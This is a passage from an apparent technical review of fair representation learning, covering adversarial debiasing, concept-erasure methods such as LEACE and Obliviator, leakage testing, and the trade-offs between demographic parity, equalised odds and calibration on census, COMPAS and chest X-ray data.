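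Some adversaries may be too small to find every trace, but size doesn't explain why Elazar and Goldberg's attacker succeeded, because it had the same architecture as their adversary. The most likely explanation is that the adversary never trains against a fixed encoder. Suppose it learns to recognise a group by a piece of slang. Gradient reversal changes the encoder to hide the slang, and the adversary has to learn another clue, starting from weights that suited the old one. The encoder only has to defeat the adversary's current weights, which it can do by moving the information elsewhere in the representation. An attacker, however, trains on a frozen encoder for as long as it keeps improving. This would also explain why five adversaries often helped more than one wide one, because different starting weights lead to different clues.

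Elazar and Goldberg repeated the race experiment ten times and collected the tweets that at least nine of ten attackers classified correctly. These tweets contained rarer words than the tweets on which the attackers split evenly. A rare word appears in few training batches, so the encoder gets few chances to neutralise it. But rare words don't fully explain the leakage. When the researchers combined parts of a leaky encoder and a guarded one, attacker accuracy was 67.8% for the leaky LSTM with guarded word vectors and 59.3% for the guarded LSTM with leaky word vectors, so most of the leakage came from how the network combined words.

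### Adversaries that look for different clues

If several adversaries help because they find different clues, it makes sense to force them apart. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, found that ordinary ensembles tend to converge on similar solutions. They added a penalty

λ_diff Σ ‖hᵢᵀhⱼ‖²,

summed over pairs of different adversaries, where hᵢ holds the hidden-layer outputs of adversary i. The penalty is zero when the two sets of outputs are orthogonal, meaning that they have no direction in common.

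They used tweets with the same dialect labels. In the training data, 40% were happy tweets in African-American English, 40% were sad tweets in Standard American English, and the other two combinations made up 10% each. The test data were balanced. Their encoder consisted of DeepMoji, a large network pretrained to predict emojis and kept frozen, followed by two trainable layers. Their attackers were linear, so the leakage figures are conservative.

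| | Sentiment accuracy | Gap in true positive rate | Race recovered from representation | Race recovered from output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 71.6% | 31.8 points | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 points | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Three ordinary adversaries | 74.1% | 12.0 points | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Diverse adversaries | 74.5% | 8.4 points | 84.5% | 61.1% |

The diverse adversaries made the network's decisions more even and its training steadier, but they left almost all of the race information in the representation. Han and colleagues concluded that none of the methods they tested offered "meaningful privacy", and they partly blamed the frozen encoder. The head had mostly stopped using race, which may be enough for a lender who publishes only decisions. It would be a failure for the company in Madras and colleagues' example, which sells representations to other firms,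 because those firms could still use the race information.

### Editing the representation afterwards

Concept erasure edits the representations of an already trained network, so the encoder stays fixed during erasure. The early methods are linear and aim to stop linear classifiers from recovering the attribute.

INLP (iterative null-space projection) trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, then removes the direction that classifier used from the representation. It repeats this with a new classifier each round until linear classifiers can no longer predict the attribute. In Han and colleagues' experiment, INLP cut the recovery of race from the representation to 66.6%, far lower than with any adversary, but sentiment accuracy fell to 68.5%. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes how R-LACE replaces the rounds with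 a game in which a linear predictor is trained to recover the attribute and a projection of limited rank is trained to prevent it.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) needs neither rounds nor a game, because it has an exact formula. *LEACE* (2023) takes zero covariance between the edited representation and the attribute as the condition for erasure. For two groups this simply means that both have the same average representation. The edit is

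z′ = z − W⁺PW(z − μ),

where μ is the overall average. The matrix W rescales the representation so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. P then picks out the direction that separates the two group averages, and W⁺ converts that component back to the original scale, ready for subtraction. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes, LEACE removes at most one rescaled direction for an attribute with two values, and no other edit of its kind achieves the same guarantee with a smaller average squared change. A typical representation from the language model BERT has 768 numbers, so the edit leaves nearly everything in place.

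The guarantee covers linear classifiers evaluated with a convex loss, such as logarithmic loss. A linear classifier computes each person's score as a weighted sum, so if the two groups have the same average representation, they also have the same average score. With a convex loss, replacing each person's score with their group's average can't raise the group's loss. Since the two averages are equal, this replacement gives everyone the same score, so the best linear classifier does no better than one that gives everyone the same score.

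Other attackers can still succeed. Suppose the representation is a single number. It is 1 for 75 of 100 Blues and −3 for the other 25, and it is −1 for 75 of 100 Greens and 3 for the other 25. Both groups average zero, so LEACE changes nothing and a logistic regression learns nothing. But a rule that guesses "Blue" for every positive number is right 75% of the time, and an attacker that memorises the four values is always right. The 75% rule is itself linear, but the guarantee does not cover it because accuracy is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that the guarantee does not cover rankings either. In this example, a randomly chosen Blue has a higher number than a randomly chosen Green 56% of the time.

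### How much could survive a perfect erasure?

To defeat every attacker, an edit must make the representation independent of the attribute. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* gives an upper limit on what such an edit can preserve. Write Z for the original representation and Z′ for the edited one. If I(Z′; A) = 0, then

I(Z′; Z) = I(Z′; Z | A) ≤ H(Z | A).

The equality holds because Z′ depends on the person only through Z, so any information Z′ contains about Z must concern differences within groups. The proof assumes that there are finitely many possible representations and that no representation occurs in more than one group. Z then determines the group, so H(Z | A) equals H(Z) − H(A). Perfect erasure must therefore remove at least H(A) bits of information about Z, which is one bit for two groups of equal size.

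Losing even one bit may remove the information that the developer needs. A hypothetical new set of borrowers is half Blue and half Green, and 70% of Blues and 30% of Greens would repay. The representation has four values, one for each combination of group and outcome. A deterministic edit that hides the group has to give both groups the same distribution. The only way to do this without erasing everything is to merge the repaying Blues with the defaulting Greens (70% of each group), and the defaulting Blues with the repaying Greens (30% of each). The edited representation keeps 0.88 of the original 1.88 bits, the most that the limit allows, but it is useless to the lender because each merged value contains as many people who would repay as people who would default.

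The limit can be reached when the groups' distributions are the same up to a relabelling, as they are here. If 70% of Blues but 50% of Greens would repay, no useful deterministic merger exists, so the edit has to assign some people at random, which loses more information. The paper's erasure method reached the limit on artificial data with matching distributions. On word vectors and GPT-4 embeddings of online comments, where it had to estimate the distributions from samples, it leaked less than earlier methods and kept about as much information as the nonlinear ones.

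### Nonlinear erasure in practice

Much of the recent work uses Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 occupations. The developer wants to erase gender and keep occupation. Nearly 54% of the people are men, so always guessing "male" gives the chance-level accuracy.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduced LEOPARD, which still uses a linear projection but chooses it by a nonlinear criterion. Training searches for a subspace in which the whole distribution of representations, not just the average, is the same for every group. The developer sets the number of dimensions to keep. The best version applies LEACE first. On frozen BERT representations, an attacker recovered gender 99.4% of the time before the edit, and a classifier recovered occupation 80.0% of the time. With 150 dimensions kept, gender recovery fell to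 55.9% and occupation recovery to 65.5%. With 50 kept, both were 54.1%. With KRaM, an earlier nonlinear method, the figures were 56.4% for gender and only 51.4% for occupation.

LEOPARD did worse on the tweets. With 15 dimensions, the attacker still recovered race 57.2% of the time, compared with 53.7% for KRaM, and sentiment accuracy was also lower, at 70.2% compared with 73.9%. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to the limits of linear projections, which may have to discard a large subspace to remove an attribute that the network encodes nonlinearly.

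*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) drops the linear restriction and measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC sums the squared covariances between smooth functions of the representation and functions of the attribute, over a family of such pairs. If the representation and the attribute are independent, every covariance is zero, and so is HSIC. With a suitable family of functions, HSIC is zero only if they are independent.

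Each round of Obliviator has two steps. First, a small encoder learns to lower the HSIC between its output and the attribute while keeping the output dependent on the original representation and, if the developer supplies them, on the task labels. The second step finds functions of this output that bring out the useful information without increasing its alignment with the attribute, and their values become the input to the next round. Because the edit is gradual, Akbari and colleagues could plot task accuracy against the attacker's accuracy until the attacker fell to chance. Earlier methods stopped well short of that, and the best of them left the attacker 12 to 14 points above chance on BERT models already adapted to their tasks.

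Removing the last few points of the attacker's accuracy took the most computing time. On one adapted BERT model, erasing gender without occupation labels took about 73 minutes, and 97% of that time was spent bringing the attacker's accuracy from 63% down to chance.

Erasing gender reduced occupation accuracy by different amounts in different language models. The curves for GPT-2 looked like those for BERT. Llama representations lost less accuracy, and representations from a DeepSeek model lost only a little even at full erasure, provided that Obliviator had the occupation labels. Akbari and colleagues infer that the trade-off partly reflects how each model entangles gender with occupation, rather than an unavoidable link between the two in the world.

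Task accuracy after erasure falls further when the sample is skewed. In one experiment, race was erased from DeepMoji representations of tweets until the attacker's accuracy fell to 55%. With each sentiment split evenly between the groups, sentiment accuracy was 74.5%, slightly below the original 75.4%. It was 69.6% when one group wrote 60% of the happy tweets and 40% of the sad ones, 62.8% when the shares were 70% and 30%, and 57.8% when they were 80% and 20%.

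### A guarantee and its assumptions

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, published in October, use a simpler design. An encoder compresses the original representation x into a code z′, and a decoder tries to reconstruct x from the code and the person's attribute a. Training minimises

‖x − d(z′, a)‖² + λ HSIC(z′, a),

averaged over the training data. Since the decoder receives the attribute separately, the code doesn't need to contain it. Everything else has to pass through the code for the reconstruction to succeed. The method uses no task labels.

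Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the attribute A, then the code carries H(X | A) bits about the original representation X, and no independent code can carry more. This is the same limit as in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*. The proof assumes that the variables are discrete and that X is a one-to-one function of A and a hidden factor U, which contains everything else and is independent of A. They state that the theorem describes codes that meet these conditions, and that training on a finite sample is not guaranteed to find one.

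The assumption that U is independent of the attribute is the hardest to accept for data about real people. Nurses are mostly women, so anyone who can reliably identify the nurses can guess their gender better than chance. Hiding gender therefore means removing some information about occupation. Simai and colleagues simulated this kind of violation by giving U three coordinates and varying how strongly the attribute depended on one of them, from not at all to completely. The attacker stayed at chance throughout. The two unrelated coordinates survived almost intact, but the third gradually disappeared as the dependence grew.

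On Bias in Bios, the method kept more information about occupation than Obliviator at about the same leakage. The Obliviator figures are a range because they include versions with and without occupation labels.

| Language model | Attacker's accuracy on gender | Occupation accuracy, Obliviator | Occupation accuracy, conditional autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 56–61% | 74% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | 56–65% | 70% |
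| DeepSeek 7B | about 57% | 50–70% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | about 63% | 66–74% | 81% |

The comparison with Llama stops nine points above chance, so it provides little evidence about full erasure. Simai and colleagues trained five versions of every method and reported the one with the best trade-off, so all the figures are optimistic. The BERT result still looks like a real advance, because a 13-point lead over the better version of Obliviator is too large for this selection to be an obvious explanation. All four language models date from 2024 or earlier.

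### How to test for leakage

A developer should train several kinds of attacker on the finished representation and report the most successful, because one kind can miss information that another recovers. In an early trial by Akbari and colleagues, neural-network attackers performed at chance, while a support vector machine, a classifier that compares new cases with selected training cases, recovered gender about 80% of the time. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions and retrained the networks, the networks did about as well as the support vector machine. The information had been there from the start, but in a form that was hard for the networks to learn. For their main results, the researchers ran three neural networks and seven support vector machines on each representation and took the highest score. They also checked whether a larger network could fit its own training examples.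 Failure to do so is better evidence of erasure than a poor score on new examples.

Weak attackers can distort comparisons between papers. Saillenfest and Lemberger used attacker networks from a standard software library whose default has one hidden layer, whereas Simai and colleagues used five hidden layers. LEOPARD no longer stood out in Simai and colleagues' tests, where it was among the methods that either leaked considerably more or lost more occupation accuracy. Attacker accuracy can also rank methods differently from other measures. Saillenfest and Lemberger also calculated minimum description length, which measures how much effort an attacker needs to predict the attribute. LEOPARD hid gender better than the earlier method FaRM when judged by attacker accuracy (54.1% against 58.8%), but worse when judged by description length.

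The test data matter as much as the attacker and should be new to the encoder, given the rise from 56.0% to 59.7% in Elazar and Goldberg's experiment. An attacker can guess the attribute from the label when the two are correlated, so Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested their attackers on balanced data even when the network's training data were skewed.

For equalised odds, the developer should run the attack separately among people with the same label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes erasure within each label from erasure over the whole population, and the difference can be large. Suppose half of each group would repay, and a number in the representation averages 1 for Blues and −1 for Greens among those who would repay, with the signs reversed among those who would default. Both groups then average 0 overall, so LEACE leaves the number unchanged, but a linear attacker can use it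 to tell the groups apart within either label.

Finally, an attacker may have both the edited representations and the function that edited them. Simai and colleagues tested this with toxicity as the attribute, using representations of text prompts from the language model Qwen2.5-7B. Attackers recovered toxicity 86.8% of the time from the unedited representations. An editing method called MiMiC, which matches the averages and covariances of the two groups, seemed to reduce this to 71.3%, about the score achievable from the text's topic alone. But MiMiC's formula is reversible, and when the researchers ran it backwards, new attackers scored 84.9%. Attackers scored 77.1% against the conditional autoencoder, which was worse than MiMiC's result before the reversal. That score did not change, because the autoencoder compresses the representation and has no inverse.

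## What does hiding the attribute cost in accuracy and in other kinds of fairness?

If two groups have different base rates, a network that hides the group completely has to make mistakes about at least one of them. In the loan example, where 60% of Blues and 30% of Greens would repay, a lender that approves both groups at the same rate makes at least 30 mistakes. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved the general rule, which gives a minimum error under demographic parity. Parity can also widen the gaps in error rates and make the same score mean different things in different groups.

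### The errors that parity forces

For each group, let p be the base rate, q the share of people who receive the positive decision, and e the error rate. If parity holds, so that q_B = q_G for Blues and Greens, then

e_B + e_G ≥ |p_B − p_G|.

Within one group, a correct decision adds the same amount to p and q, so only mistakes can make them differ. Each mistake adds one person to only one of them. Mistakes of opposite kinds cancel in p − q but not in e, so |p − q| ≤ e.

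The next step uses the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Going from p_B to p_G by way of q_B and q_G gives

|p_B − p_G| ≤ |p_B − q_B| + |q_B − q_G| + |q_G − p_G|.

Finally, the middle term is zero under parity, and the first step lets us replace the outer terms with e_B and e_G. The proof doesn't depend on how the network reached its decisions, so the theorem applies to every encoder, head and training method.

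If parity holds only approximately, the middle term stays and the result becomes

e_B + e_G ≥ |p_B − p_G| − |q_B − q_G|.

Each percentage point of parity gap the developer tolerates lowers the minimum error by one point. A perfect predictor has a parity gap equal to the base-rate gap, and at that gap the minimum error is zero.

Zhao and Gordon proved a similar limit for representations. The best score an adversary can get on Madras and colleagues' measure caps the parity gap of any head, so a head's error rates in the two groups must sum to at least the base-rate gap minus that score. For the loan applicants, whose base rates differ by 0.30, a best score of 0.10 means that any head's error rates sum to at least 0.20. This minimum rises as the encoder hides the group better.

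The two groups' error rates must add up to at least the base-rate gap, so at least one group must have an error rate of half the gap or more, which is 15% for the loan applicants. The theorem does not determine which group that will be, and the bound does not depend on group size. If Greens made up 1% of applicants, a lender could have a 30% error rate for Greens and none for the other group, and still be right about 99.7% of all applicants.

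No stronger rule could hold in every case. Suppose every Blue would repay and no Green would, so the base-rate gap is 1. Approving everyone satisfies parity, with an error rate of 0 for Blues and 1 for Greens. These sum to 1, which equals the gap.

### Why the minimum does not predict the loss

The limit can be loose, as the Adult test counts from the 2018 experiment by Zhang and colleagues show. The base rates are 10.9% for women and 30.0% for men, so any model that satisfies parity on these people must have error rates for the two groups that sum to at least 0.191.

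The ordinary model's error rates were 7.1% for women and 17.4% for men, which sum to 0.245. That is already above the theorem's minimum for a model with parity, even though the ordinary model had a parity gap of 17.2 points. The theorem therefore leaves open the possibility that a model with parity could make fewer mistakes than the ordinary one. Nobody should expect that in practice, because census columns predict income poorly, which the theorem does not take into account. The theorem limits how accurate any model with parity can be, but it can't be used to predict how much accuracy a given model will lose when a developer debiases it.

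The loss can also be larger than one would expect from the theorem. The rival network in the loan example approves 80 Blues and 40 Greens, and its error rates of 20% and 10% already sum to the minimum of 0.30. Parity would still add 20 mistakes. Suppose the lender knows only the applicants' scores, which are 0.75 for those approved and 0 for the rest. Theller can then equalise approvals with the fewest extra mistakes by refusing 40 of the 80 Blues who score 0.75. About 30 of those 40 would have repaid and 10 would have defaulted, so the lender avoids 10 mistakes but makes 30 new ones, and the error rates now sum to 0.50.

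A lender who is not allowed to look at the group does far worse. Any rule that favours the higher score favours Blues, who have it twice as often, so only rules that treat both scores alike satisfy parity. The best such rule refuses everybody, and its error rates sum to 0.90.

In *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022) showed that the minimum error under demographic parity equals the solution of a Wasserstein barycentre problem, which finds the single distribution that several given distributions can be turned into with the least total movement of probability. The result holds for noisy labels and any number of groups and classes. It covers classifiers that may use the protected attribute and may decide some cases at random. A network without access to the attribute can at best match that minimum.

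Zhao and Gordon tested their theorem on the Adult data, using a network with three hidden layers and an adversary attached to the last one. The base rates in the data are 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, a difference of 0.197. The last column below is this difference minus the parity gap. Under approximate parity, the sum of the two groups' error rates can't be lower than this value.

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the two error rates | Parity gap | Minimum sum |
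|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

They described the rising errors as consistent with the theorem, but any model's errors must be. Raising the adversary's weight to 5 removed five sixths of the parity gap and lowered overall accuracy by less than one point. Raising it from 5 to 50 narrowed the gap by only another 0.004 and lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. In that last step, the theorem's minimum for the errors rose by 0.004 while the errors themselves rose by 0.065, so parity required almost none of the extra loss. The overweighted adversary had probably damaged the representation.

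Zhao and Gordon also proved that hiding the group limits the difference between the two groups' error rates, provided that the labels contain little noise and the best prediction rule is nearly the same for both groups. The Adult data evidently do not meet these conditions well, because the difference fell only from 0.115 with no adversary to 0.112 at the highest adversary weight.

### Parity, equal error rates and calibration

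The best-known dispute about fairness criteria concerned COMPAS, a program that scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS labelled Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the score was calibrated, since defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate whatever their race. Both statements were true, and later work proved that when base rates differ between groups, only a perfect score can satisfy both criteria.

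Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a short proof that any two of parity, equalised odds and calibration conflict when base rates differ. They start from an identity about the whole distribution of scores. For approval rates, with TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, it becomes

q_B − q_G = p_B(TPR_B − TPR_G) + (1 − p_B)(FPR_B − FPR_G) + (p_B − p_G)(TPR_G − FPR_G).

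Equalised odds makes the first two terms on the right zero, and parity makes the left side zero, so the last term must also be zero. When base rates differ, this requires TPR_G = FPR_G, which means the network approves people who would default at the same rate as people who would repay.

In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) give an example with 8,000 invented mortgage applicants. Of 6,000 experienced workers, 2,000 would repay on time, as would 200 of 2,000 young workers. In each group, a classifier approves 30% of those who would repay on time and 30% of those who wouldn't. It satisfies both parity and equalised odds, but is no more accurate than approving 30% of applicants at random. Bargh and colleagues want anyone who relies on parity as a legal test to compare the groups' base rates first.

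By the same identity, parity requires a weighted average of the gaps in true and false positive rates to offset the last term, so at least one of those gaps is as large as the base-rate gap multiplied by TPR_G − FPR_G. If the lender's network satisfied parity and its true positive rate among Greens were 50 points above its false positive rate, at least one of the gaps between Blues and Greens would be 15 points or more. The conflict between parity and equal error rates is small where base rates are close or the network predicts poorly.

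Parity conflicts with calibration when two groups have different base rates of repayment. If every score equals a person's true chance of repaying, a group's average score equals its base rate. Parity gives both groups the same distribution of scores and therefore the same average, so the scores cannot be calibrated for both.

When groups repay at different rates, a score can't satisfy both calibration and equalised odds unless it predicts repayment perfectly. By Bayes' rule, the odds that someone with a given score will repay are their group's overall odds of repayment multiplied by the ratio of the score's frequency among people who repay to its frequency among people who default. Under equalised odds, this ratio is the same in both groups. For approved applicants in the original loan example, it is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. The overall odds of repayment are 60 to 40 for Blues and 30 to 70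 for Greens, so 80% of approved Blues would repay but only 53% of approved Greens.

This last conflict applies to scores but can disappear for decisions, as Parikh and colleagues note. The lender could score approved Blues 0.80 and refused Blues 0.30, and approved Greens 0.53 and refused Greens 0.11. These scores are calibrated in both groups, and a single threshold of 0.5 produces the same decisions as before, so equalised odds still holds. But the scores reveal the group, so an encoder that hides the group from an adversary within each label would rule them out. Hiding the attribute is therefore a stricter requirement than making fair decisions.

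How closely a model can meet each fairness criterion also depends on the data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes adjusting the decisions of trained models towards one criterion at a time. For a model of student data, adjusting for equalised odds cut the equalised odds gap by 64%, but adjusting for parity cut the parity gap by only 9%. For a model of medical survey data, the reductions were 12% for equalised odds and 81% for parity.

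### Hiding the group overall or within each label

Parikh and colleagues used these known conflicts to work out which fairness criteria each kind of hidden representation allows. Marginal invariance gives demographic parity to every head that receives only the representation. When base rates differ, it therefore rules out equalised odds and calibration by group for any network with useful scores. Class-conditional invariance gives equalised odds but rules out demographic parity and, unless prediction is perfect, calibration.

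Features that hide the group both overall and within each label carry no information about the label, by the same identity that ruled out parity together with equalised odds. Smola and Smola claim in their abstract that any features which remove group information also remove all predictive signal, but their proof requires both kinds of invariance. Hiding the group only overall (marginal invariance) can leave useful information. In Zhang and colleagues' small synthetic dataset, the debiased score still helped to predict the label within each group.

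Class-conditional invariance has another drawback, which no measure based on the label can detect. It requires sick women and sick men to have the same distribution of representations even if their illness differs. Suppose 70% of sick women at a clinic have severe disease, perhaps because doctors diagnose them later, and 30% of sick men do. An encoder might assign a "high" code to the worst half of each group and a "low" code to the rest. Every woman with the high code then has severe disease, but only 60% of the men do. Among patients with the low code, 40% of the women have severe disease and none of the men do. Equalised odds can still hold exactly, because the label records only that all these patients are sick. A doctor who used the code to decide whom to treat first would treat some mildly ill men before some severely ill women.

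### Results on census records

Parikh and colleagues tested both kinds of invariance on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. Besides Adult, the tabular data covered occupations in a Dutch census, credit defaults in Taiwan, violent crime in US communities, and reoffending among defendants scored by COMPAS. They ran tests with natural base rates, with equal base rates, and with 50% or 75% of the positive examples removed from the group with the lower base rate. Varying the alignment strength, input features, model size and random seed gave 1,800 tabular runs, and the X-ray experiments added 60.

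Most runs used fair normalising flows, which estimate each group's distribution and learn an encoding that makes those distributions more similar. Adversarial training had failed to remove sex from the X-ray representations, so these experiments provide more evidence about the effects of invariance than about adversarial training.

The table gives results for Adult and the Dutch census after half the positive examples among women were removed. That left training base rates of 6% for women and 31% for men in Adult, and 20% and 62% in the Dutch data. Parikh and colleagues call this condition "shift-50", but training and test data have the same base rates, so it involves no distribution shift. AUROC is the chance that a random person with the positive label scores higher than a random person without it, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The calibration gap is the difference between the groups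 in how far the average score is from the base rate.

| | AUROC | Parity gap | Equalised odds gap | Calibration gap | Attacker's AUROC, overall | Attacker's AUROC, within a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, ordinary | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Adult, marginal | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Adult, class-conditional | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
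| Dutch, ordinary | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Dutch, marginal | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Dutch, class-conditional | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

Marginal alignment nearly eliminated the parity gap but made most other measures worse. This was clearest on the Dutch data, where ordinary training had come close to equalised odds without optimising for it, and marginal alignment made the equalised-odds gap six times as large. On both datasets, the calibration gap ended up close to the base-rate gap (0.25 for Adult and 0.42 for the Dutch data), as it must when two groups have the same average score.

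The ordinary Dutch model was also poorly calibrated. It did not receive sex as an input, and the other columns predicted sex less reliably than the Adult columns did. Its predictions probably fell between the two sexes' base rates, overestimating women's chances and underestimating men's. A network that encoded more about sex might have been fairer by this measure.

Aligning the whole representation also reduced accuracy more than parity required. When Parikh and colleagues aligned only the final scores on the Dutch data, the parity gap was just as small, but AUROC fell only to 0.81, compared with 0.71 when they aligned the whole representation. The equalised odds gap was still 0.26.

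With class-conditional alignment, AUROC stayed within 0.03 of ordinary training on all five tabular datasets. Attackers could still predict the hidden attribute better than chance overall, but mostly because it is correlated with the label. Among people with the same label, the attackers' predictions were close to chance. The true label alone predicted sex with an AUROC of about 0.63 in Adult and 0.71 in the Dutch data, roughly what the attackers achieved.

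The fairness gains from class-conditional alignment are less certain than the table suggests, because the paper's separate results for each random seed under the same condition do not match the table. In the per-seed results, the equalised odds gap is 0.41 to 0.48 for Adult, which is worse than ordinary training, and 0.06 to 0.07 for the Dutch data. Attackers could still identify sex within a label in those Adult runs, with an AUROC of about 0.8, so the two sets of figures must describe different models. Together, they suggest that the method delivers equalised odds only where it succeeds in hiding the group within each label. For marginal alignment, the per-seed results match the table.

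The results also depend on the decision threshold. Those above use the threshold that best separated positive from negative labels on validation data, which was about 0.2 for Adult. At the default of 0.5, the comparison on Adult reverses, with an equalised odds gap of 0.39 for ordinary training and 0.06 for marginal alignment. The aligned model predicted a high income for so few people that its gap could not be large. On the Dutch data, marginal alignment widened the gap at both thresholds, to 0.31 and 0.22.

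On the other three datasets, marginal alignment widened the equalised odds gap for Taiwanese credit and US communities but narrowed it for COMPAS, from 0.15 to 0.11. So marginal alignment does not always widen the gap, even though it conflicts with equalised odds in theory, because ordinary training may already have left the model far from equalised odds.

### Results on chest X-rays

The X-ray results are stronger evidence for the same point. The task was to detect edema (fluid in the lungs) or cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), and the researchers again removed half the positive examples among women. The base rates of edema in the test data were 20.5% for women and 30.9% for men.

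| Edema | AUROC | Parity gap | Equalised odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Marginal | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Class-conditional | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Marginal alignment halved the equalised odds gap with almost no loss of accuracy. The cardiomegaly results were nearly the same. The gap fell from 0.09 to 0.05 under marginal alignment and to 0.01 under class-conditional alignment.

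This is compatible with the theory once the size of the conflict is considered. At an AUROC of 0.83, the true positive rate typically exceeds the false positive rate by about 0.5 at the best threshold. Multiplying this difference by the base-rate gap of 0.104 gives 0.05, which is about the gap that remained after marginal alignment, down from 0.10 with ordinary training. A milder setting of marginal alignment did better than the strongest one, with an equalised odds gap of 0.02 and a parity gap of 0.07. Alignment probably first closed the difference in error rates and then, as it neared full parity, opened one in the other direction.

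Both kinds of alignment made calibration worse. Under the strongest marginal alignment, the average predicted risk of edema was 7 points too high for women and 3 points too low for men, while with ordinary training both averages were within about a point of the truth. This is a serious problem for a doctor who reads the score as a risk. Class-conditional alignment reduced the miscalibration by only about a third.

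Attackers could predict sex from the ordinary X-ray representations with an AUROC of 0.98, whereas the edema label alone would allow about 0.55. Class-conditional alignment reduced the attackers' AUROC to about 0.60 and lowered diagnostic AUROC by 0.01. Parikh and colleagues conclude that developers should remove only the demographic information that accurate and fair prediction doesn't need. They see no reason to prefer marginal to class-conditional invariance, and advise against marginal invariance unless base rates are nearly equal.

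In one set of X-ray experiments by Parikh and colleagues, an adversary for marginal invariance left an equalised odds gap of only 0.03 for edema, but attackers could still recover sex with an AUROC of 0.95. The network had become fairer without hiding the attribute. The researchers suspect that many reported benefits of adversarial debiasing arose this way, with the adversary acting as a mild restraint on training. If they are right, those benefits are real, but they are not evidence that networks should be trained for invariance.

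### A way round the theorem

Zhao and Gordon's limit depends on parity, so a method that aims for equalised odds can avoid it. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, built such a method, and Gordon was one of the team. It trains two adversaries, one on people with the positive label and one on people with the negative label. With q₁ and q₀ for these adversaries, and Z for the representation, training looks for

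min over g and h, max over q₀ and q₁: BER(h(Z), Y) − λ[BER₀(q₀(Z), A) + BER₁(q₁(Z), A)].

BER is the balanced error rate, defined here as the false positive rate plus the false negative rate. A subscript of 0 or 1 restricts it to people with that label. Error rates have no useful gradients, so the software minimises logarithmic losses instead, weighting each class by the inverse of its share of the data.

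If the adversaries cannot predict the attribute better than chance within each class, the representation has the same distribution for every group in that class, and every head that uses it satisfies equalised odds. The parity gap can then be as large as the base-rate gap, at which point Zhao and Gordon's lower bound on error is zero. Equalised odds does not by itself force any mistakes, because a perfect predictor satisfies it.

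Zhao and colleagues also showed when equalised odds brings equal accuracy. If equalised odds holds, the difference between the groups' error rates is exactly

|p_B − p_G| × |FPR − FNR|,

where FNR is the false negative rate. For the loan network that is 0.3 × |0.3 − 0.2|, or 3 points, which matches its accuracies of 76% and 73%. A developer can thus have equalised odds and equal accuracy together, by making false positives and false negatives equally common.

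In their experiments, the method worked best on the COMPAS data, where 47% of defendants reoffended. It reduced the gaps in accuracy, equalised odds and parity, and added fewer errors than the other adversarial methods they tried, including that of Madras and colleagues. On Adult, only this method brought the difference in error rates close to zero, compared with about 0.12 for the others, but the error rates themselves rose substantially. Only a quarter of the people in Adult are high earners, so the balanced loss weights a mistake about a high earner as heavily as three about low earners. As a result, the network produces many more false positives while avoiding only a few false negatives.

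The remaining errors can still be large after the forced ones are removed. The paper's guarantee limits the sum of the two error rates to twice the balanced error rate. For the loan network, that limit is 1.0, while the actual sum is 0.51. The guarantee also assumes perfect alignment, which adversarial training may not achieve. When Parikh and colleagues gave an adversary the label in their X-ray experiments, attackers still recovered sex with an AUROC of 0.95. The equalised odds gap for edema was 0.07, larger than with the adversary for marginal invariance.

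Splitting the data by label also leaves each adversary with fewer examples. The dataset on crime in US communities has only 1,994 rows, and one combination of group and label had fewer than 80 rows in the test data. On this dataset, class-conditional alignment widened the equalised odds gap from 0.20 to 0.28, but the results varied so much between seeds that the change may mean little.

Equalised scores are not calibrated when base rates differ between groups, and Zhao and colleagues did not know how much accuracy a calibrated system would have to lose. A developer can recalibrate the scores separately for each group, but that requires the protected attribute at the moment of decision and puts back the information that the adversaries removed.

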